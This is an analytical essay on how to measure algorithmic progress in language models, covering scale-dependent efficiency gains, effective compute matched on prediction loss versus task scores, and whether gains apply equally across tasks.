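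Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from replacing Kaplan's allocation rule with Chinchilla's, assuming that the Chinchilla scaling law is correct. They worked out the loss that Kaplan's rule would produce with compute C, then divided C by the compute that Chinchilla's rule would need for the same loss. Their formula gives almost no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the two rules give nearly the same allocation, but a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and a more than 40-fold gain at 10²⁵. A test at the scale of the original study would have shown little gain. The historical effect is less certain, because nobody knows how many developers followed Kaplan's rule.

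### Reconstructing a decade of progress

Putting these pieces together, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, for a model trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. It has three parts:

- The switch from LSTMs to Transformers that followed Kaplan's rule contributes 352-fold, or 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale.
- The Chinchilla correction contributes 3.7-fold, or 16%.
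- The changes that they treat as independent of scale contribute 2.6-fold, or 12%. Most of this is the assumed 2-fold gain from mixture-of-experts models.

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total is equivalent to 2.1-fold a year and is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate. Better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations and errors in the extrapolation could each explain some of the difference.

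The same calculation gives a much smaller gain for small models. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, it could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would imply over ten years. On this account, companies with large compute budgets gained far more from new algorithms than people training small models did. Much of the apparent progress also needed no new discoveries after the Transformer and Chinchilla, because their advantage kept growing as training runs became larger. This would make past progress a poor guide to a software intelligence explosion, in which hardware stays fixed.

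### Fast progress against one baseline and none against another

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference method. Consider a developer that trains a new mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with the same algorithm but 4.1 times as much compute, which is about the historical growth rate. Gundlach and colleagues assume that such a model is always twice as efficient as a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token. They calculate that its gain over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year. If the gain over an LSTM starts at 1,000, the series looks like this:

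| Year | Training compute, relative to the first model | Gain over a dense Transformer | Gain over an LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 2 | 1,630 |
| 2 | 17 | 2 | 2,660 |
| 3 | 69 | 2 | 4,330 |

Algorithmic progress is 63% a year when measured against the LSTM and zero when measured against the dense Transformer, although the models are identical in both columns. Effective compute therefore grows 6.7-fold a year by the first measure and 4.1-fold by the second, and after five years the two totals differ by a factor of more than 11. Both calculations are correct. The LSTM figure measures how far the old method has fallen behind, but a forecaster would be wrong to take it as evidence that researchers were still finding better algorithms.

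*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses a similar thought experiment to argue that Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time is mostly an artifact. Their data cover the years when Transformers replaced LSTMs, and the growing gap between the two could look like steady improvement. If this explanation is right, an analysis restricted to Transformers should find much slower progress.

A Transformer's measured gain over an LSTM also depends on which LSTM is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues chose a plain LSTM to represent the period before Transformers. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared 380 training runs of xLSTM, a modern descendant, with 292 runs of a dense Transformer based on Meta's Llama 2. xLSTM had lower loss for the same compute, across almost five orders of magnitude of compute. With xLSTM as the baseline, the dense Transformer's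 gain would be less than 1.

### When no amount of compute is enough

Sometimes no amount of compute would let the old method match the new one. Suppose the old method's loss levels off at 3.0, while the new method reaches 3.0 with 10²² FLOP. A new model trained with slightly less than 10²² FLOP matches an old model trained with vastly more compute, so its effective compute is finite but extremely sensitive to small errors in the measured loss. A new model trained with 2 × 10²² FLOP has a loss below 3.0, which no old model can reach, so its effective compute is strictly undefined, though it could informally be called infinite.

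*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* raises the possibility that early image classifiers would need arbitrarily large amounts of compute to match recent ones. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) makes such a limit explicit by fitting a curve in which the share of problems solved levels off at a ceiling. If one training recipe had a ceiling of 50% and another had a ceiling of 60%, the second's compute-equivalent gain over the first would be undefined at a score of 55%, because no amount of compute would get the first recipe to that score.

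In their power laws for LSTMs and Transformers, Gundlach and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that both designs have the same irreducible loss, 1.9, which they regard as a property of the text. Separate fits for each design also gave values close to 1.9. But their largest models still had losses around 4, too far above 1.9 to show whether a plain LSTM would ever get that low. If it leveled off at a higher loss, the gain at large scales would be higher than their estimate, or undefined.

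### Which advances need large amounts of compute?

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tried to separate advances that help mainly in large runs from those that help at any scale. They classed the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models, sparse attention and multi-query attention as compute-dependent. Sparse attention lets each token draw on only some of the earlier tokens, and multi-query attention reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. Their compute-independent group includes layer normalization, rotary position encoding, and FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention on a chip.

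Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* bases its reasoning partly on the observation that some algorithms appeared only in the largest models. This is weak evidence about training efficiency, because developers may use a technique in large models for other reasons. Multi-query attention, for example, is useful mainly because it makes a finished model cheaper to run.

Sanderson and colleagues' own experiments are more informative. They trained GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

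| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sparse attention and multi-query attention did better in the larger model, as Sanderson and colleagues expected. But the supposedly compute-independent gains shrank, and the combined gain fell by almost half. The comparison covers only two model sizes, about a factor of two apart, so it can't establish a trend in either direction.

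The figures for the larger model are also inconsistent. Both compute-dependent techniques reached a lower minimum loss than the baseline, which should give a gain of at least 1 under the stated formula, yet the reported gains are below 1. When a technique failed to reach the baseline's final loss, Sanderson and colleagues used the technique's own best loss as the target instead. This gives a finite gain, but for an easier target, and the gain might differ at the original one.

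In these experiments, the combined gain was close to the product of the separate gains. For the smaller model, the three separate gains multiply to 3.65, and the measured combined gain was 3.48. The amount of overlap therefore seems to depend on the techniques, and there may be no general correction for it.

There is better evidence that mixture-of-experts models belong in the compute-dependent group. For *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models and found that the advantage over dense models grew with compute. Their formula predicted a gain of more than 7-fold at 10²² FLOP for a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time. To check this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model matched the dense one with about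 a seventh of the compute.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites this result to argue that Gundlach and colleagues understate the scale-dependent share by assuming a constant 2-fold gain. Replacing that with a scale-dependent 7-fold gain in their reconstruction would raise the share from 88% to about 97%. But Tian and colleagues' design is from 2025, so the higher figure may not apply to models available in 2023.

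### Extrapolating from small models

The reconstruction's main weakness is that it extrapolates far beyond its experiments. Gundlach and colleagues' largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, using roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Their estimate for 2023 is for a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, almost five orders of magnitude larger.

Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues kept the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed and changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. An earlier version of the work, which they presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, had a total of 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure. The share due to scale-dependent changes was more stable. It was close to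 90% in the earlier version and stayed above half in all their sensitivity tests.

Those tests vary the size of the gap between the exponents but don't check whether the gap is real. Poor tuning of the LSTMs could have created some or all of it. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings at each size might improve the LSTM's slope. They tested one alternative, an LSTM with two layers instead of one, and it performed worse at every size.

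Research on optimizers shows that the effects of tuning can be mistaken for effects of scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that the best new optimizers were 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as efficient at 1.2 billion. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that much of this decline came from using the wrong settings in larger models. The gain stayed near 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters with better rules for adjusting the settings, but quickly disappeared with incorrect ones. Qiu and colleagues also point out that a 2% change in loss can mean a 40% change in estimated compute, so modest tuning errors can easily hide or create a trend.

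Some gains still depend on scale after careful tuning. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, fitted separate settings for each design they tested. One design, which adds layers to a Transformer during training, was 1.55 times as efficient as a standard Transformer at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 times as efficient at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. A training run with eight times the largest compute used for the fit matched the predicted curve. Chen and colleagues project that the design would be 2.7 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP, but they note that constant gains are more common.

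That projected increase from 1.55 to 2.7 is less than a doubling over five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues' exponents imply that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would grow about 25-fold over the same range. A constant multiplier may therefore approximate many refinements to the Transformer tolerably well, but it would be badly wrong for another change as large as the one from LSTMs to Transformers.

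## Should models be matched on prediction loss or on task performance?

Which of two models has more effective compute can depend on whether they are matched on prediction loss or task performance. Loss is better for studying pretraining because it changes smoothly and researchers can measure small differences in it. Task scores are a better guide to what a finished model can do because they include gains from post-training, but they are harder to convert into compute.

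### Two ways to call models equal

Suppose the reference method, trained with compute C, reaches a loss of L_ref(C) on a fixed text and a score of S_ref(C) on a fixed set of tasks. A new model has loss L_new and score S_new. Its loss-matched effective compute, C_loss, is the solution to

L_ref(C_loss) = L_new

and its task-matched effective compute, C_task, is the solution to

S_ref(C_task) = S_new

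C_loss and C_task are equal if the same curve relates loss to score for old and new models. If every model with a loss of 0.9 scores 60%, an old model that matches a new one's loss will also match its score. This is roughly true of base models (models that have only been through pretraining) that were trained in similar ways. Among them, lower loss goes with higher scores regardless of model size, although on some tasks scores stay at the level of guessing until loss falls below a threshold. If newer models score higher than older ones at the same loss, C_task is larger than C_loss, and their ratio measures the progress that loss matching misses.

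Task matching, unlike loss matching, also needs a rule about post-training. A base model often does badly on an exam because nobody has trained it to answer questions, so S_ref depends on how much post-training the reference model gets. All the gains from post-training count as progress if the reference model gets none, but almost none of them count if it gets the latest post-training.

### What prediction loss leaves out

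Published losses usually use natural logarithms rather than the base-2 logarithms that measure surprise in bits. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this loss is also called log-perplexity. A log-perplexity of 0.90 corresponds to a perplexity of e^0.90, or about 2.5, which means that the model gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 41% over the text.

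Prediction loss is averaged over every token in the test text, so a long text can reveal differences between models that an exam with a few hundred questions would miss. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

The choice of text matters, because a model that has improved at predicting code may not have improved as much at predicting novels. The text also has to be new to the model. Questions from public tests are often already in the training data of models trained on the public internet. According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for tracking training runs, OpenAI therefore tested on its internal code when it developed GPT-4.5, because it keeps that code out of the training data.

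Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total surprise of 900 units each. If one model's tokenizer divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's divides it into 1,200, their losses are 0.90 and 0.75 per token. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Dividing the total surprise by the number of characters instead removes this difference, though it doesn't make results on different texts comparable.

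Loss can also be high for reasons that have little to do with ability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), describes a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to tokens that do occur, but it could otherwise be extremely capable. Milder versions of this problem could arise from ordinary choices about training data.

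Even an accurate loss figure doesn't show which abilities a model has. Davidmanheim quotes Pachocki's prediction that further transformative capabilities will appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 (a perplexity of about 2, or the uncertainty of a coin toss for each token), and his admission that he doesn't know what they will be. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a comment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

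### What task scores get wrong

Task scores are closer to what users care about, but each benchmark is informative for only part of the time it is in use. The newsletter Understanding AI traces this pattern in scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4% and GPT-3 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4%, but GPT-4o scored only 88.7% a year later, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%.

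Near that ceiling, small differences in score correspond to large differences in compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the score rises along a logistic (S-shaped) curve from 25% to a ceiling of 93.5% as the logarithm of compute increases. Going from 91.5% to 92.5% would then take about twelve times as many doublings of compute as going from 60% to 61%. A few badly worded questions could change a strong model's estimated effective compute severalfold.

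The Epoch Capabilities Index reduces this problem by combining benchmarks of different difficulty, so some are always in their informative range. It can't correct for companies that train models specifically for the kinds of tasks in benchmarks. A model trained on thousands of competition problems may have a high score and high task-matched effective compute without a similar improvement on other kinds of tasks.

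Scores can also be unstable during training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, OLMo3 32B, an open model, scored 81% on one test after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The paper's explanation is that the model switches between copying patterns from the text and working out the underlying rule. If the reference method behaves like this, the same score occurs at several levels of compute, so the equation for C_task has several solutions. Averaging over many tasks and saved versions of the model should help, but loss rarely needs such averaging.

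### Turning a fall in loss into a multiplier

Loss matching requires a scaling law for the reference method. The simplest one uses total compute:

L = E + A × C^(−a)

Here E is the irreducible loss, or floor, and a determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks. If loss falls from L₁ to L₂ along this curve, subtracting E from each and dividing one by the other cancels A:

(L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E) = (C₂ / C₁)^a

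Raising both sides to the power 1/a gives the growth in effective compute:

C₂ / C₁ = ((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/a)

Take an invented example in which loss falls from 0.90 to 0.76 and a is 0.1. The floor is unknown.

| Assumed floor, E | Loss above the floor, before and after | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 and 0.76 | 5.4-fold |
| 0.3 | 0.60 and 0.46 | 14-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.30 and 0.16 | 537-fold |

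The measured losses are the same in every row, but the model has removed about a quarter of the loss it could remove if the floor is 0.3, and nearly half if the floor is 0.6. Since a is 0.1, the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power, which greatly magnifies this difference. The result also depends on the exponent. With a floor of 0.3, changing a from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the result from 14-fold to 3.8-fold, and changing a to 0.05 increases the result to about 200-fold.

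The multiplier includes the growth in actual training compute. If the developer in this example used ten times as much compute for the second model, a floor of 0.3 would imply a small improvement in training methods, with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.4, while a floor of 0.6 would imply a very large improvement, with a gain of 54.

A change of tokenizer can make estimates from the same formula very misleading. With a floor of 0.3 and a = 0.1, the difference between 0.90 and 0.75 in the tokenizer example looks like an 18-fold gain in effective compute, although the two models predict the text equally well.

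Researchers can estimate E and a by training models of many sizes with the reference method and testing them all on the same text. But even the largest run stays above the floor, so they have to extrapolate it. They can't substitute values from other studies either. For example, the floor of 1.9 that Gundlach and colleagues used for web text is about twice the losses OpenAI reports on its own code, so it can't be the floor for that code. The effective compute derived from loss is therefore usually imprecise, even though loss itself can be measured very precisely.

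### Has pretraining suddenly accelerated?

The problem of conversion became more pressing in November 2026, when Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI base models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on code from the company's codebase. Companies rarely release such figures, and Pachocki acknowledged that these would show competitors where OpenAI stood. He published them to support a proposal for shared limits based partly on loss.

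The series is nearly flat for years. Don't Worry About the Vase notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was an exception. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2's loss was far lower than GPT-5.2's.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two connected straight lines to the series, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The factor depends on how one fits the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

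A sevenfold acceleration in loss does not mean a sevenfold acceleration in effective compute. If loss starts at 0.90 and a is again 0.1, the earlier slope would mean that effective compute grew about 1.5-fold a year with a floor of 0.3, or 2.1-fold with a floor of 0.6. The later slope would mean 20-fold or about 1,500-fold growth a year, respectively. These figures are illustrative, since nobody outside OpenAI knows the right constants, but they show how little one can infer about compute from the published series alone.

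The graph also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better methods. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training FLOP on the horizontal axis instead of dates. That version could show whether OpenAI's newer models need less compute to reach a given loss or were just trained with much more compute.

#### A backlog of improvements

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, argues that the sudden fall may reflect a backlog. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, according to gw, who calls this common knowledge. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as the product of two years of research. Once its pretraining problems were solved, OpenAI could also use computing capacity that had built up in the meantime, in several larger runs that might have overlapped.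 Outside estimates put the length of the largest runs at three to four months, and gw estimates a gap of five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, so the timing is plausible.

This account requires only ordinary human research, without any large speedup from AI systems. gw presents it as the default explanation, not as an established fact, and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

If gw is right, the slope since February 2026 combines gains that researchers made over a much longer period, and extrapolating it would be a mistake. METR's two slopes imply an average fall of about 0.05 a year from late 2022 to late 2026, which is still twice the earlier rate but far less than seven times it.

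The backlog explanation accounts for both the flat years and the fall that followed. It also fits the little that is known about Anthropic, which published its own series in December. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. An industry-wide speedup would probably have made the two companies' patterns more similar, but they used different texts, so the comparison is too weak to settle the matter.

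#### A measurement artifact

The shape of the graph could also be partly an artifact of the measurement, a concern that Don't Worry About the Vase attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord. The post adds that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small. Its author doubts that an artifact explains the pattern but doesn't rule it out.

One possible source of distortion is a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI may not have corrected for. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to divide text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. Without a correction, GPT-4o would look worse than it should compared with GPT-4. That would make the early part of the series too flat and exaggerate the later acceleration, but it couldn't cause the fall in 2026.

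Ivanov also discusses Ord's criticism that recent models train with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code may have improved more than their loss on other text. This could explain some of the fall. Ivanov found that the emphasis on code made little difference for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He measured perplexity on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, and the three results were strongly correlated. However, individual datasets agreed less reliably, and OpenAI's series uses only one. Any improvement in predicting code would be real, but it would be a poor estimate of the improvement in predicting other text.

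### Equal loss and unequal ability

The best evidence that loss and task performance can separate comes from comparing models one at a time. In December 2026 Kaplan set OpenAI's loss figures beside scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, gives these approximate values:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
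| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, so their loss-matched effective compute is the same. The equal loss suggests that o1 uses GPT-4o's base model or something very close to it. But o1 was also trained with extensive reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and it scores 15.5 points higher on the AECI. If, for illustration, ten times as much compute added ten points to the AECI, task matching would give o1 about 35 times the effective compute of GPT-4o, rather than the same amount.

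GPT-4.5 and o3 rank in opposite orders on prediction loss and task performance. GPT-4.5 predicts text better, and with the illustrative constants from earlier, its loss-matched effective compute would be 1.6 to 2.5 times that of o3. But its task score is 12 points lower. Changing the floor or exponent can't remove this disagreement, because a lower loss always means more compute on the reference curve.

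Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses, but their AECI scores are 130, 133 and 140. It matters that these models come from one company because, as oaoage explains, each company measures loss on its own code. According to the article, only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Even the slopes should be compared with caution, because the same fall in loss represents more compute when loss is close to its floor.

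The AECI figures have limits too. According to third-party notes on Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's version uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and the internal and public data overlap little. Its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's as a result. Anthropic also had a reason to look for examples like these, since Kaplan was arguing that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Still, a gap of 15.5 points at the same loss is large, and two equally capable models would show it only on a very unusual set of benchmarks.

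### Accelerations at different times

Loss and task performance also show different trends over time. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was barely falling. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, sped up by 40% around October of that year. The timing roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models such as o1. In a separate analysis of four measures of capability, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three. A separate straight line for reasoning models fit those three best, starting higher and rising two to three times as fast as the line for other models.

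The pattern reversed in early 2026. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's capability index shows a break at that time. METR would have expected one because it thinks loss is probably related to at least some aspects of intelligence.

Progress appears to have accelerated in 2024 if models are matched on task performance, but in 2026 if OpenAI's models are matched on prediction loss.

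Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggest an explanation in a note summarized by Techkoll, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its research reports. They propose that models differ both in how well the base model predicts text and in how effectively the finished model uses many output tokens to work through a problem. The two capability indexes reflect both because they allow models to use output tokens flexibly. If OpenAI gained mostly from longer reasoning in 2024 and 2025 and then mostly from better pretraining in 2026, its scores could rise steadily even though its loss didn't improve steadily.

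This is plausible, but it requires the faster gains from pretraining to have arrived just as the gains from longer reasoning slowed. It would be more convincing if somebody tested old and new models with the same limit on output tokens and found a break in 2026.

Industry-wide trends may also hide differences between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) argues that the 2024 acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index was OpenAI's alone. Anthropic's scores began to rise about twice as fast only in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, when it adopted reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale. OpenAI's fall in loss in 2026 would then have a separate cause.

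### How much progress does loss miss?

Comparisons between individual models show that loss can miss a great deal, but not how much it misses on average. Ivanov estimated the average for open-weight models, whose loss anyone can measure. He used the 19 reasoning models with an available base model and a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for his equipment. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

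He fitted an equation of this form:

ECI = constant + p × log-perplexity + q × release date

He adjusted log-perplexity so that it didn't depend on the tokenizer, and measured it on text newer than any model's training data. The important coefficient, q, estimates how much the score rises each year among models whose base models predict text equally well, so it would be zero if loss captured all progress.

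Models with the same loss improved at an estimated rate, q, of 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). Using Epoch AI's method, Ivanov found that the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era. The first rate is 52% of the second (95% interval 35% to 75%).

This can be expressed in terms of effective compute if we also assume that points on the index are proportional to the logarithm of compute. If task-matched effective compute grew 100-fold over some period, the part associated with loss would be only about 9-fold. Ivanov's interval corresponds to a range of about 3-fold to 20-fold. A forecaster who relied on loss alone could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

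The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores, but this is less conclusive than it sounds because the equation was fitted to only 19 models, and both better prediction and later release dates go with higher scores. Using a different test text or making other simple changes barely affected the 52% estimate. Restricting the analysis to a single developer's models could change it more, although 52% stayed within the margin of error.

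The release date is also a proxy for everything else that changed over those 18 months. Reinforcement learning probably explains part of the rise in scores at a given loss, but learning from stronger models' outputs, longer answers, and training aimed at the benchmarks may also contribute. Ivanov's 52% therefore measures what loss fails to capture about benchmark scores, which may be more than it fails to capture about general ability.

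The share of progress that loss misses probably also varies between models. Ivanov included only reasoning models, so his estimate omits the initial jump from ordinary models to reasoning models. The gain from GPT-4o to o1 did not show up in loss at all. Loss may miss much less of the progress in OpenAI's models since February 2026, because their loss has been falling quickly while their scores have stayed on the earlier trend. Ivanov is unsure whether his result applies to the leading companies' closed models, and a single factor for converting loss-matched effective compute into task-matched effective compute would probably be wrong for most of them.

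## Does an efficiency gain apply equally to all tasks?

An efficiency gain probably does not apply equally to all tasks. Since 2024, progress has sped up on several measures of programming and mathematics but not on every test, and models with nearly equal overall scores can differ widely on particular kinds of task. However, most of this evidence compares scores, and a difference in scores does not by itself establish a difference in compute.

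### What uniform progress means

Suppose the reference method, trained with compute C, scores S_ref,t(C) on a task t, and a new method trained with the same compute scores S_new,t(C). The compute-equivalent gain on that task, G_t, is the solution to

S_ref,t(G_t × C) = S_new,t(C)

Progress is uniform if G_t is the same for every task. A new model then has the same effective compute whichever task a researcher uses to measure it.

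A weaker claim, that scores on different tasks rise together, is generally true, but it doesn't mean progress is uniform. Suppose training compute stays fixed while better methods multiply effective compute each year by 3 for coding and by 1.5 for legal reasoning. If both scores rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, each follows a straight line over time, and the two are perfectly correlated. Yet after five years, effective compute has grown 243-fold for coding and less than 8-fold for legal reasoning.

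### What an average hides

Take an invented method that brings a 20-fold gain in coding, a 4-fold gain in question answering and no gain (a factor of 1) in a third skill, such as judging whether a chart is easy to read. Because gains multiply, the natural average is the geometric mean:

(20 × 4 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 4.3

The average gain of 4.3 times is close to the figure for question answering, but it is nearly five times too low for coding and implies a large improvement in judging charts that never took place. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would have an average effective compute of 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but its effective compute would be 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for coding and still 10²⁵ FLOP for judging charts.

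The average also depends on which tests go into it. Replacing the chart test with a second coding test raises it from 4.3 to 11.7, with no change to the models. Anyone who builds a broad index has to make such choices. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. They left out industries such as government and real estate to focus on the fields where they expect the best models to matter most. That suits their purpose, but someone who weighted industries by their share of the economy would get a different average from the same models.

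### Equal improvements can have unequal value in compute

Even if two scores improve by the same amount, the gains in compute can differ. The equation from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which capability is k log F + b, shows why if each task gets its own slope, k, and its own term for algorithms and data, b. The gain on task t is then

G_t = e^(Δb_t / k_t)

where Δb_t is the improvement that compute doesn't explain. Suppose this improvement is 0.3 on two tasks, and the slopes are 0.2 and 0.1. The gains are e^1.5, or about 4.5, and e^3, or about 20. The task with the larger gain is the one that extra compute helps less, because the old method would have needed far more compute to make the same progress on it.

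Researchers therefore can't tell from a table of benchmark improvements alone whether progress is uniform. They also need the slope for each task, which is hard to estimate. Even with all benchmarks combined, the *Rosetta Stone* estimate based on the LLaMA 2 models has a 95% interval from 1- to 10-fold a year. Splitting the benchmarks by subject would leave less data for each slope and probably widen the intervals.

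### Three accelerations and one steady trend

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared trends on four measures. The first two were the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. Epoch AI built the third from several sets of mathematics problems, ranging from school competitions to research-level questions. The fourth used WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

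Epoch AI tested eight curves on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted them to the earliest models, checked how well they predicted later ones, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their typical error over the following six months. For the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the best fit was the pair of lines described earlier, with a steeper one for reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact speedup is uncertain. For WeirdML V2, a single straight line was best. The main conclusions held whether Epoch AI used only record-setting models or all major numbered releases.

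If progress were uniform, the same growth in effective compute would drive all four measures, and an acceleration in three of them should also appear in the fourth. The difference in growth could be large. Suppose that effective compute had been growing 10-fold a year and that each measure rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. A slope two to three times as steep would then mean growth of 100- to 1,000-fold a year on the three accelerating measures, compared with 10-fold on WeirdML V2.

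Epoch AI's proposed explanation is that WeirdML V2 restricts models unusually tightly. They get five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on such conditions. If that is right, the exception is narrower than it first seems. WeirdML V2 is itself a programming test with automatic scoring, so rates of progress could differ even between two programming tests because one of them lets a model use tools and keep correcting its work.

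Progress on WeirdML V2 could also have accelerated without Epoch AI detecting it. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 scores from before reasoning models, which is a short baseline for finding a change in slope. Several things changed within the same few months, including the amount of reinforcement learning and the length of models' answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

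The three measures that show acceleration mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, which makes it easy for developers to use reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Its comparison includes no measure of such tasks, so it could miss the largest differences in the rate of progress between tasks.

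The comparison also cannot show whether one skill improved more than another between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, because Epoch AI used those two models to set the scales of both the mathematics index and the ECI. They are 20 points apart on both, even if the real improvement was much greater in mathematics. The comparison can still show that progress sped up at different times on different measures.

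### Similar overall scores and different abilities

Comparisons between current models are less formal, but they cover more kinds of work. Epoch AI now publishes separate versions of its index for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the main index, two points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

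If ten points again correspond to a tenfold increase in compute, GPT-6 Astra has about 1.6 times Fable 5.1's effective compute on the main index but only half as much in software engineering, so the ranking depends on the task. But these differences are small, and the scores aren't very stable. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.1's main score had risen to 166 by late October, a change as large as the original gap between the two models' main scores.

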